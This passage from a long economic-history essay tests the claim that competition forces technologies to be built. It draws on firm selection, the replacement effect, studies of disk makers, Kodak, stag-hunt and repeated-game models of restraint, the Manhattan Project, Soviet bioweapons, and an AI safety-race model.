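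He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road the traffic will be on after a day, even though none of the travellers knows. If the stations moved to a different road, the traffic would soon be there instead, even though no traveller had changed route.

In Alchian's economic example, wages rise, and every businessman in an industry tells a researcher that he doesn't adjust his workforce when this happens. The firms that happen to use fewer workers for each machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm in the industry becomes more mechanised. For this reason Alchian thought that questionnaires could not settle whether wages affect employment. A new technology can spread in the same way, without any owner changing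 their mind or any firm going bankrupt. If firms using a new machine start with 10 per cent of an industry's output and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the others stay the same size, the users' share reaches 41 per cent after ten years and 81 per cent after twenty.

Selection is a good argument for forced adoption and displacement, but a poor one for development. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. If no firm tries a technology, no firm suffers for ignoring it. The first attempt has to come from something else, perhaps a large number of inventors or an accident. Alchian noted that firms often copy a successful rival badly and sometimes discover an improvement by doing so.

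To survive, firms also need only positive profits, not the highest possible ones. A shop that owns its building and has loyal customers can ignore a better technique for decades. Ken Greer's photography firm had no such protection, since its clients could compare prices and leave. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, mainstream economists value the article as a defence of the idea that firms maximise profits, while evolutionary economists claim it as a revival of their own approach. Friedman's rule depends on something close to the mainstream reading, in which only firms that take every profitable opportunity survive, but Alchian's own argument is weaker.

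We should also be careful about drawing lessons from companies that survived. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A company that adopted a technology early and prospered may also have been lucky. To find out, we would need to know how many others adopted it and failed.

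Firms can see failure coming and adapt. In the early 1980s Intel was still mainly a maker of memory chips, and Japanese companies were making them better and more cheaply. Intel's profits fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985. Tedlow describes Grove asking Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do. Moore answered that a new chief executive would get the company out of memories. They did it themselves, dismissing some 8,000 people in 1986, and Intel then prospered with microprocessors. Competition had forced Intel to act, but it responded by giving up a product, an option that "by you or to you" leaves out.

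### Competition between states

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, has extended the selection argument to states in a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. A society can organise its technology in many ways, but if it falls far behind its neighbours in wealth or weapons, they may conquer it or dictate terms to it. Over time, the societies that remain powerful are those that adopted the technologies that confer power, or copied them before it was too late.

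Japan's rulers, for example, had shut out nearly all Western trade for more than two centuries when Commodore Matthew Perry took American steam warships into Edo Bay in 1853 and demanded that they open the country's ports. Within fifteen years reformers had overthrown the shogun's government, and the new rulers then introduced railways, factories and a modern army. Japan could do without these things as long as no stronger power threatened it.

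Dafoe qualifies his argument from competition, mainly by the scale of analysis. Over centuries and across whole societies, competition may leave few workable paths, but a close look at one workshop or one decade will show the choices and quarrels that the social shaping school describes. He also treats his theory as a special case of a broader one, in which societies select technologies by many criteria, including taste and the interests of powerful groups. The determinist result follows only where military and economic competition is strong enough to override the other criteria. That is plausible for steamships and steel, but less so for the shape of the bicycle, which had little military importance.

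Some statistical evidence supports Dafoe's theory. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by others. According to the summary on PoliSciData, they found that adoption was faster when power was spread more widely among states, and that the distribution of power changed before adoption did. The theory predicts this pattern. But there is only one international system, so it is hard to rule out other things that changed over the same periods, such as trade or the cost of transport.

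Selection also works differently on states than on firms. Thousands of firms close every year, but conquest has almost never eliminated a recognised state since 1945, so a badly run state can survive for a long time. If competition makes states adopt technology today, it must do so mostly through fear and imitation, which depend on what leaders believe about their rivals.

### Which firm builds first

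Even if competition ensures that somebody builds a product, it may not be an established firm, even though established firms usually have the money, engineers and customers. The economist Kenneth Arrow described one reason in 1962, now called the replacement effect. A monopolist can have less to gain from an innovation than a newcomer has, because part of what the monopolist earns from the new product only replaces what it was earning from the old one.

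Suppose an established firm earns 8 from an old product. If it also sold a new one, it would earn only 10 in total, because most buyers of the new product would have switched from the old one. If an outsider launched the new product instead, the outsider would earn 4 and the established firm's earnings would fall to 3. Launching the new product would cost either firm 3, which is not deducted from the earnings in the table.

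| Who sells the new product | The established firm earns | The outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 0 |
| The established firm | 10 | 0 |
| The outsider | 3 | 4 |

If the established firm is safe from entry, it gains 2 by launching the product and pays 3, so it doesn't launch it. An outsider that can enter gains 4 for the same cost, so it does. The outsider earns less from the product than the established firm would, but it has no existing sales to lose.

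In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that the threat of entry can reverse this. Suppose that whoever develops the product first can patent it and keep the other out. The established firm then compares 10 with the 3 it would be left with after the outsider's launch, instead of with 8, so being first is worth 7 to it and only 4 to the outsider. The established firm can always outbid the outsider if a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn between them, here 10 against 7. This motive, called pre-emption, is close to Friedman's advice to do it before someone does it to you.

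Competition can also help keep an existing technology off the market, because a firm that pre-empts a rival doesn't have to launch the product. If the patent costs 0.5 and the launch costs the remaining 2.5, the established firm does best to buy the patent and leave it unused. It then keeps 7.5, compared with 7 if it launches the product and 3 if it does nothing. Gilbert and Newbery recognised that their argument implied such unused patents.

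Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can weaken the motive further. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm that spends more is sure to win. In a real research race, nobody knows who will succeed or when, and the established firm keeps its old profits until somebody does. If it hurries, it ends those profits sooner. The outsider has no such profits to lose, so it has more reason to hurry. Reinganum found that when an innovation is big enough to make the old product worthless, the established firm invests less than its challenger.

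Money already spent can have a similar effect. Rtischev (2016), in *How the sunk costs of incumbents make entrants important for innovation*, shows that it can lead a rational established firm to innovate less than an entrant. If the firm's old machines are already paid for and cost 6 per unit to run, while new machines would cost 7 per unit including their purchase, it should keep the old ones. An entrant would have to buy either type, so if the old type costs it 9 per unit and the new type 7, it picks the new. Rtischev concludes that competition among established firms produces less adoption of new methods than competition that includes entrants. Having several rivals therefore doesn't prove that a firm is under strong pressure to adopt, because they may all own the same old machines.

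*Disruptive Timing* models an entrant that chooses when to enter a market. By entering early or by waiting, the entrant can sometimes delay or deter the established firm's switch.

Such reluctance is not necessarily a mistake. Around 1991 Grove was tempted to commit Intel to RISC, a newer and more elegant style of processor design that engineers across the industry admired. Two of his executives objected that Intel would be cutting short one of the most profitable franchises in business and giving its competitors an equal start. Grove gave way, and years later he told Tedlow, "We almost wrecked the company." He made a good deal of money by staying with the older design, even though he had called it a fundamental rule that whatever can be done will be done.

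### Hard disk makers

Theory alone can't show whether the replacement effect or pre-emption is stronger. Studies comparing research spending across industries haven't settled it either. Igami's 2011 draft on the disk industry lists some that found more innovation in concentrated industries, some that found less, and some that found the most at intermediate levels of concentration. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because market structure is partly a result of past innovation.

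Makers of hard disk drives offer a better test because they came and went so fast. In the first chapter of *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Clayton Christensen recalls that a friend recommended these companies to him as the closest thing in business to fruit flies. Every few years a smaller drive displaced the previous size. According to Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of established makers moved to a new size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

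In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Mitsuru Igami (2017) tried to find out why. He used annual trade reports from 1981 to 1998, which recorded prices, sales and the firms in the market, including firms that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one. He focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both sizes went into desktop computers and so competed for the same buyers.

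He first estimated from prices and sales how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, and so how many of its own sales an established firm would lose to its new drives. He then estimated production costs and profits for different numbers of competitors. Next he estimated the innovation costs that best explained whether firms switched, waited, entered or left each year. He could then use the complete model to simulate the industry with one motive removed at a time. To remove the replacement effect, for instance, he split each established firm into two independent businesses, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones.

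In the published version, the replacement effect explains at least 57 per cent of the gap between established firms and entrants. The 2013 draft, which gives more detail on the other motives, put it at 51 per cent. Without pre-emption, the gap would have been 59 per cent wider. The established firms were slow even though they had good reason to get in first and could switch more cheaply. Entrants paid more than twice as much to start making the new drives, though Igami notes that this figure includes the cost of setting up a business, and that entrants may have been better at the innovation itself.

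The estimates also show that the pressure to adopt the new drives faded as rivals adopted them. In the draft, an established firm's chance of adopting them in a given year rose to 37 per cent just before 1988 and then fell to about 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and it would not have paid another firm to join them. The firms that hadn't switched were better off selling old drives to a shrinking market until it disappeared. This resembles the version of the two-firm example in which the laggard earns 7.

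When the innovation is a cheaper way of making the same thing, the pressure may grow instead. *Offshoring as Process Innovation* (Igami, 2013), a preliminary paper on the same industry, found that disk makers' incentive to move production to cheaper countries increased as more of their rivals did so, and that firms became increasingly likely either to move or to leave the industry. When a rival lowers its costs, its competitors are worse off, so they lose more by waiting.

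The 57 per cent figure comes from one model of one industry. The model assumes that managers correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop, which is generous to them. Also, nobody doubted that the product would arrive, since engineers throughout the industry knew which size was coming next. More important for the rule, the reluctance of established firms didn't keep the 3.5-inch drive off the market, because entrants built it. The replacement effect can hold back a technology only if newcomers are unable or unwilling to take it up.

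### Kodak's digital camera

Kodak is the usual cautionary tale about the replacement effect. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer there, built what is generally regarded as the first digital camera. In the popular version of the story, Kodak's managers hid the invention to protect their film business, other companies developed it, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

Some of this is right. Film was extremely profitable, and Sasson has described managers who couldn't see why anyone would want to look at photographs on a television. In 1989 he and a colleague built a much better camera, similar in form to a modern one. He later told the New York Times that the marketing department refused to sell it because it would reduce film sales, which is almost exactly the reasoning that the replacement effect describes.

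The popular version leaves out how bad the first camera was. It weighed about 3.6 kilograms and took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels, less than a hundredth of what Sasson thought consumers would require. He guessed that reaching that resolution would take 15 or 20 years. Kodak could not have sold this camera to the public in 1975, and it had nothing ready to sell for most of the time it is supposed to have been suppressing the product. It also could not stop other companies from developing electronic cameras. Sony demonstrated one for still pictures in 1981, and Fuji and others followed.

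Kodak began selling a digital camera for professionals in 1991, made one of the first consumer models for Apple in 1994, and by 2005 sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Its patents on digital imaging earned it billions of dollars. But none of this replaced the profits from film. Customers who bought digital cameras stopped buying film and mostly stopped ordering prints. Margins on the cameras were thin because dozens of firms could assemble them from standard electronic parts. Smartphones then took most of the market for simple cameras.

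Kodak's managers wasted time, and the company might have done better if it had moved sooner. But although Kodak helped develop digital photography, other companies also forced the change on it. Its Japanese rival Fuji lost its film business as well, and survived largely by using its knowledge of chemistry to make other products, including films for flat screens. For both companies, finding something else to sell mattered more than building digital cameras early.

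### Where the pressure is weak

In the numerical example, the established firm did not build a useful product because nobody else could enter the market. A secure monopoly is the clearest case in which competition does not force a firm to build. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A monopolist may still innovate, since a gain of 2 is worth a cost of 1, but it can choose when to do so.

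Patents can create such a position. Rodime, a Scottish company, was the first to produce 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, and three years later it obtained an American patent on the whole idea of a drive that size. Several competitors paid for licences before a court of appeals ruled against some of its claims in 1995. Igami simulated what would have happened if the courts had unexpectedly upheld the patent in 1988. All of Rodime's competitors would have had to stop making the new drives, which would have given Rodime a monopoly from 1990 and left consumers much worse off. Rodime would still have made the drives, but competition could not have forced any other firm to make them. In reality, Rodime gave up manufacturing in 1991, even though it had followed the rule before any of its competitors.

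Official licences protect incumbents in a similar way. From 1937 New York City limited the number of taxis that could pick up passengers on the street, and each needed a permit called a medallion. An owner who ignored a better way of matching cars with passengers risked little, because a more efficient newcomer could get a medallion only by buying one from an existing owner. Uber and similar companies eventually entered under the separate rules for cars booked in advance, and medallions that had sold for over a million dollars in 2014 lost most of their value within a few years. This fits Grove's remark that technology gets around legal obstacles, although in this case it took more than seventy years.

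Customers can also make competition push firms to abandon a technology. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind. It sold well at first. But public opposition grew, and in 1998 a smaller chain, Iceland, announced that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand food. Its larger rivals followed over the next year or so, and the purée disappeared from the shelves. The technology worked and had been profitable, but each supermarket now feared being the last to sell it.

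## When rivals can hold back together

In the two-firm example, building paid each firm 4 more whatever its rival did, so both built and ended up poorer. This result depends on the numbers in the table and on the firms choosing only once. If either changes, two rivals that would both prefer that a product not be built can sometimes hold back, even without a government to stop them.

### How sure a firm must be of its rival

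Suppose a firm that builds alone now earns 9 instead of 14, and the other payoffs stay the same. Customers who dislike the product could cause this change by moving to a competitor that doesn't sell it, as British shoppers could when Iceland dropped genetically modified ingredients. They can't do this if both firms sell the product. Liability can have a similar effect, because courts often judge negligence partly by what is customary in a trade. A firm that takes a risk alone is therefore easier to sue than one that does what all its competitors do.

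A firm that expects its rival to abstain will now abstain too, because abstaining earns it 10 and building earns it 9. If it expects its rival to build, it will still build, because building earns it 6 and abstaining only 2. Either outcome is therefore stable once both firms expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, although any of them could leave and catch a hare.

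The firm's best choice depends on q, the probability that its rival builds. Abstaining earns an average of 10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q, while building earns 9(1 − q) + 6q = 9 − 3q. Abstaining is better when 10 − 8q > 9 − 3q, so the firm should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival builds below 20 per cent.

More generally, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is what the firm loses by building when its rival would have abstained (10 − 9 = 1), and b is what it loses by abstaining when its rival builds (6 − 2 = 4). A threshold of 20 per cent is demanding. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance that it builds at one half, expects 7.5 from building and 6 from abstaining. The threshold would rise to 50 per cent if the lone builder earned only 6, or if a firm that abstained while its rival built earned 5 instead of 2. Protecting firms that abstain can therefore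 work as well as penalising those that build.

Talk of inevitability can change the decision by raising q. When q is 10 per cent, abstaining earns 9.2 and building earns 8.7, so the firm abstains. If the firm hears often enough that the product is coming whatever anyone does, and raises its estimate to 30 per cent, abstaining earns 7.6 and building earns 8.1. The firm then builds, even though the product, its cost and its customers are the same as before.

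The firm must also consider how the same talk has affected its rival. It may put the chance that the rival wants the product at 15 per cent, and see a further 10 per cent chance that the rival would prefer to abstain but has become convinced that everyone else is going ahead. Together these make a 25 per cent chance that the rival will build, so the firm builds. If the rival reasons in the same way, it builds too, and each firm's prediction about the other comes true.

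People may talk like this for reasons unrelated to their rivals. The Substack writer jodi7768, in *The inevitability fetish*, argues that technology executives call AI inevitable because they need investors' money, and that AI would be less inevitable without it. But rivals hear these claims too. In the stag hunt, a firm that secretly plans to build would do better to reassure its rivals, since it earns 9 if they don't build and 6 if they do.

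For the same reason, a firm learns little from its rival's promise alone to abstain, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 about a game of this kind. Each firm gains if the other abstains, whatever it plans to do itself, so honest and dishonest firms would make the same promise. To lower its rival's estimate of the chance that it will build, a firm has to do something that would hurt it if it were planning to build, such as signing a contract with a large penalty or letting the rival inspect its laboratories.

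Restraint is also harder when there are more rivals. Suppose there are five, any one of which could reduce an abstaining firm's earnings to 2 by building. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds stays below 20 per cent only if each has less than about a 4.4 per cent chance of building. With ten rivals, the limit is 2.2 per cent.

### Repeated play and slow detection

Suppose the lone builder again earns 14, but the firms now face the same choice every period, with no known end. Each abstains until it catches the other building, and from then on it builds every period. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. Let k be the number of periods a firm can cheat before its rival finds out and responds.

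A cheating firm earns 14 per period for k periods and 6 per period after that, instead of the 10 per period it would have earned by abstaining. It therefore gains 4 per period at first and loses 4 per period later. In today's money, the gain is 4(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) and the loss is 4δ^k/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which is true when δ^k is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

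| Weight on the next period (δ) | Latest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period |
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

Verification therefore only has to expose a cheat before the early profits outweigh the later losses. It can also be unreliable, if inspectors come back often enough. If each period's inspection has a fixed chance of catching a cheat, that chance only needs to be (1 − δ)/δ, or about 11 per cent when δ is 0.9. False alarms are a bigger problem, because under this strategy a single mistaken accusation ends the restraint for good. Firms can guard against this by punishing a suspected cheat for only a few periods, but then they have to detect cheating faster.

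By the same formula, cheating must be detected sooner if firms expect the contest to end soon, because they have less to lose from future punishment. With yearly periods and a weight of 0.95, detection within 13 years is enough to deter cheating. A 15 per cent chance each year that the market disappears lowers the effective weight to about 0.81 and the limit to three years. Detection must also come sooner if cheating gives a firm a lasting lead. With a weight of 0.9, if the cheat goes on earning 8 instead of 6 after its rival responds, the limit falls from six periods to three. If it goes on earning 10 or more, no inspector can deter it, however quick. Anyone designing an agreement among AI companies or states would have to ask how much of a cheat's lead its rivals could recover.

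Rivals have kept up this kind of restraint, though not always for good purposes. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. The European Commission found that they had assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available. A tank is easy to measure, so any of them could have caught another cheating soon after a new model went on sale. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Competition had not forced these firms to use the better technology. Competition law can also prohibit firms from agreeing to hold back harmful technology.

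### The Manhattan Project

States developing weapons have often had to estimate q with very little information. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had at first kept quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he worked on the bomb to prevent its use, because he thought that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it.

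In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence reports to support this, but assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had started earlier. At about this time the Americans moved from research to production, and the Germans decided not to. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Each side had misjudged its rival by relying on its own view of the problem.

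Compton's fear was still reasonable in 1942, because the stakes were so high that even a small chance of a German bomb justified building one. Suppose that facing a nuclear-armed Hitler without a bomb would have been 99 times as bad as building one unnecessarily. Then a is 1 and b is 99, and it makes sense to build if the chance of a German bomb is more than 1 per cent.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had decided that the German project was making no real progress. It had found no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would need, and the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist, were too easy to follow. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat the conclusion as final while some reports remained unexplained.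 That November, eight months before the first American test, Allied investigators reached Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes their scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who later wrote that they had found "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

Groves had some reason to be cautious. In a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, Houghton describes how officials had believed the German project was well ahead of theirs, and how the Soviet Union later built a bomb almost four years sooner than American experts expected. But a demand to remove every doubt is almost impossible to meet, and by the winter of 1944 Germany had almost no chance of finishing a bomb before losing the war. If fear of Germany had been the only reason for the project, it should have stopped or at least slowed. It continued,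 and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which was unable to build one.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained publicly for the first time why he had left. At a dinner in Los Alamos in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He was writing more than forty years later and did not claim to remember the exact words. Rotblat was already unhappy at the time of the dinner, because the size of the American effort had convinced him that Germany could not match it, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, he asked to leave.

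The security service at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but the file also contained dated conversations that he could easily show were invented. The chief of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened him with arrest if he did. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. As far as the article's writer knew, no other scientist left for Rotblat's real reason.

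Rotblat later listed the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how their work was used. None of these reasons depended on Germany building a bomb. The rule that a rival will do it if you don't helps explain why the scientists started the project, but not why they finished it. And because Rotblat had to keep quiet, his colleagues could not learn that one of them had considered the evidence and decided the race was over.

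### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons. Britain had already proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the American and Soviet negotiators removed two important provisions from the British draft: on-site inspections and a ban on research. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

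The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Over the following years it grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them run by a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By Leitenberg's figures, the programme's reserve factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order.

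The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the former weapons scientists whom he and Leitenberg interviewed had attended KGB briefings on this point. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. Soviet officials had a limited chance to see for themselves. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

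What the leaders believed is much less clear. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from their raw reports that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped the armed forces obtain money, and officials further down could not check the claims. A common story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Visits to military sites could not disprove this.

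Ken Alibek, a physician who helped direct the programme and later moved to the United States, came to a harsher conclusion. He wrote in his memoir *Biohazard*, in a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that there was no serious American programme, and that they used the story to give their scientists a sense of urgency. When he went to inspect American sites in December 1991, his superior ordered him to come back with evidence of weapons, but he found none. Alibek has a stake in this account, since it makes scientists like him victims of deception, but Leitenberg also reports that Soviet intelligence never located an American programme between 1971 and 1992.

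American intelligence may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send false messages that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former diplomat Garthoff (2000) asked whether the deception had been a little too clever.

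In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that a false belief about the United States may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The two statements are compatible, because a false report could have enlarged one part of a programme that was going ahead anyway. The question can't be settled while the Soviet records of the original decision stay closed. The Central Committee papers historians have obtained date only from 1986 to 1992 and contain no mention of the deception.

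There were plenty of other motives. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which lagged far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that the quotation is authentic, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that it was Ovchinnikov who won over the leadership. Zilinskas also lists other factors behind the decision, including an existing weapons organisation that wanted to survive, a military habit of copying American technology, fear of war with China as well as the United States, and the programme's good chance of staying secret.

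That secrecy is a reason to doubt that the leaders acted mainly out of fear. A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so Rotblat's argument for the atomic bomb could not justify a hidden arsenal of germs. The germs could still have been useful for retaliation. Zilinskas argues that the weapons' military appeal was surprise, since other countries could not prepare defences against weapons they didn't know existed. In the two-firm table, this corresponds to the attraction of earning 14 while the rival abstains, rather than the fear of being left with 2. If that advantage was the main motive, better evidence of American restraint might have persuaded many of the scientists, but probably not the leaders.

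Detection was far too slow to deter the Soviet Union. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other countries no effective way to check. The programme came to light only in 1989, when the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking its promise for more than 17 years. If each period is a year and the next year counts 0.9 times as much as the current one, seven undetected years would have been enough to make cheating worthwhile.

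The United States didn't carry out the punishment that the model assumes, either. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government without success on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, but the United States did not restart its own programme. Its restraint had never depended on Soviet compliance, since Nixon had acted before there was a treaty. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued in a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that American research would pioneer methods that other states could copy. A country that thinks a weapon does it more harm than good has reason to abstain even if its rival builds one, so the pressure the rule describes doesn't apply to it.

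### Knowing a rival's progress and knowing its intentions

Knowing more about each other doesn't always make rivals safer, though both cases might suggest it does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to show that the effect depends on what they know. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and they choose how much care to take but not whether to build it.

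Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing its safety.

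Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

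Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. With µ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

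More teams make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win without taking risks. The effect can reverse when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For the five teams in the table that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

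Knowing each other's capabilities adds to the danger because teams can see when the race is close. If everybody's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to reduce its safety until overtaking it would take more risk than the second team finds worthwhile. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If it has a lead of 0.1 and enmity is 1, its AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know their positions can't react to a narrow lead in this way.

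This result holds on average, but a leader who discovers a large lead can take more care. In the five-team example, the leader is far enough ahead about a third of the time to take more care than it would have taken in ignorance. The Allies were in this position after learning at Strasbourg that they had an enormous lead. By the model's logic, they could have slowed down with no risk of losing to Germany. When enmity is low and risk-taking counts for more than skill, public knowledge of capabilities can also be safer than private knowledge. But in this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

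The model's main limitation is its assumption that somebody always builds the AI. It can be used to examine how safely development happens, whereas the stag hunt is used to examine whether it happens at all. In the stag hunt, a firm needs to know what its rival intends to do. Convincing evidence that the rival will abstain lowers q and makes abstaining the better choice. But evidence that the rival is only a month from a working product may do the opposite, even if the rival has no plan to finish it, because it shows how quickly the rival could break its word.

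An inspector who can confirm that a laboratory isn't building something will often also learn how well it could. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their private knowledge secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, but they admit that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. Engineers have found a partial solution for nuclear warheads. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts developed equipment that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, so inspectors could check a declared warhead without learning its design.

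Military planners often object that intentions are a poor basis for restraint, because a government can change its mind overnight but needs years to build a weapon. The Soviet Union's signing of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 supports them, since its leaders didn't intend to comply. Repeated inspection partly answers the objection, because it checks what a rival is doing rather than relying on its promises. It works best when building a weapon takes a long time and is hard to hide. The Manhattan Project needed enormous factories to enrich uranium, whereas a vaccine plant can look much like one that makes anthrax.

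## Feasible technologies that were held back

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. If people often refuse technologies that would bring them money, power or fame, that would be strong evidence against the rule. But most of the technologies we don't have are missing for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of interest, so we need a way to tell these cases from refusals.

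### A test for restraint

Before we count a missing technology as a case of restraint, we should ask five questions:

- Was it feasible?
- Did an identifiable person, firm or state stand to gain a lot from it?
- What stopped them?
- How long did they hold back?
- Did someone else do it in the meantime?

A technology can be held back only if it is feasible, and refusing it takes no effort if nobody stands to gain from it. How much a case counts against the rule depends on how long the technology was held back and whether others built it. If someone else builds it a year later, the rule's prediction that "someone, somewhere" would do so was right, even if the first person's refusal was sincere.

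Supersonic passenger flight was feasible but offered airlines little gain. Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Pan Am, TWA and other airlines gave up their options to buy it because the costs made them not want it, not because they were resisting a temptation. Only the British and French national airlines ever bought any, and nobody built a successor when they retired it.

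The law also had some influence. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise, which closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But the ocean routes stayed open, and airlines didn't order more Concordes for those either. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the American aviation regulator to lift the ban, which may allow a better test of its influence. If new supersonic airliners then make money over land, the ban was more important than it now seems.

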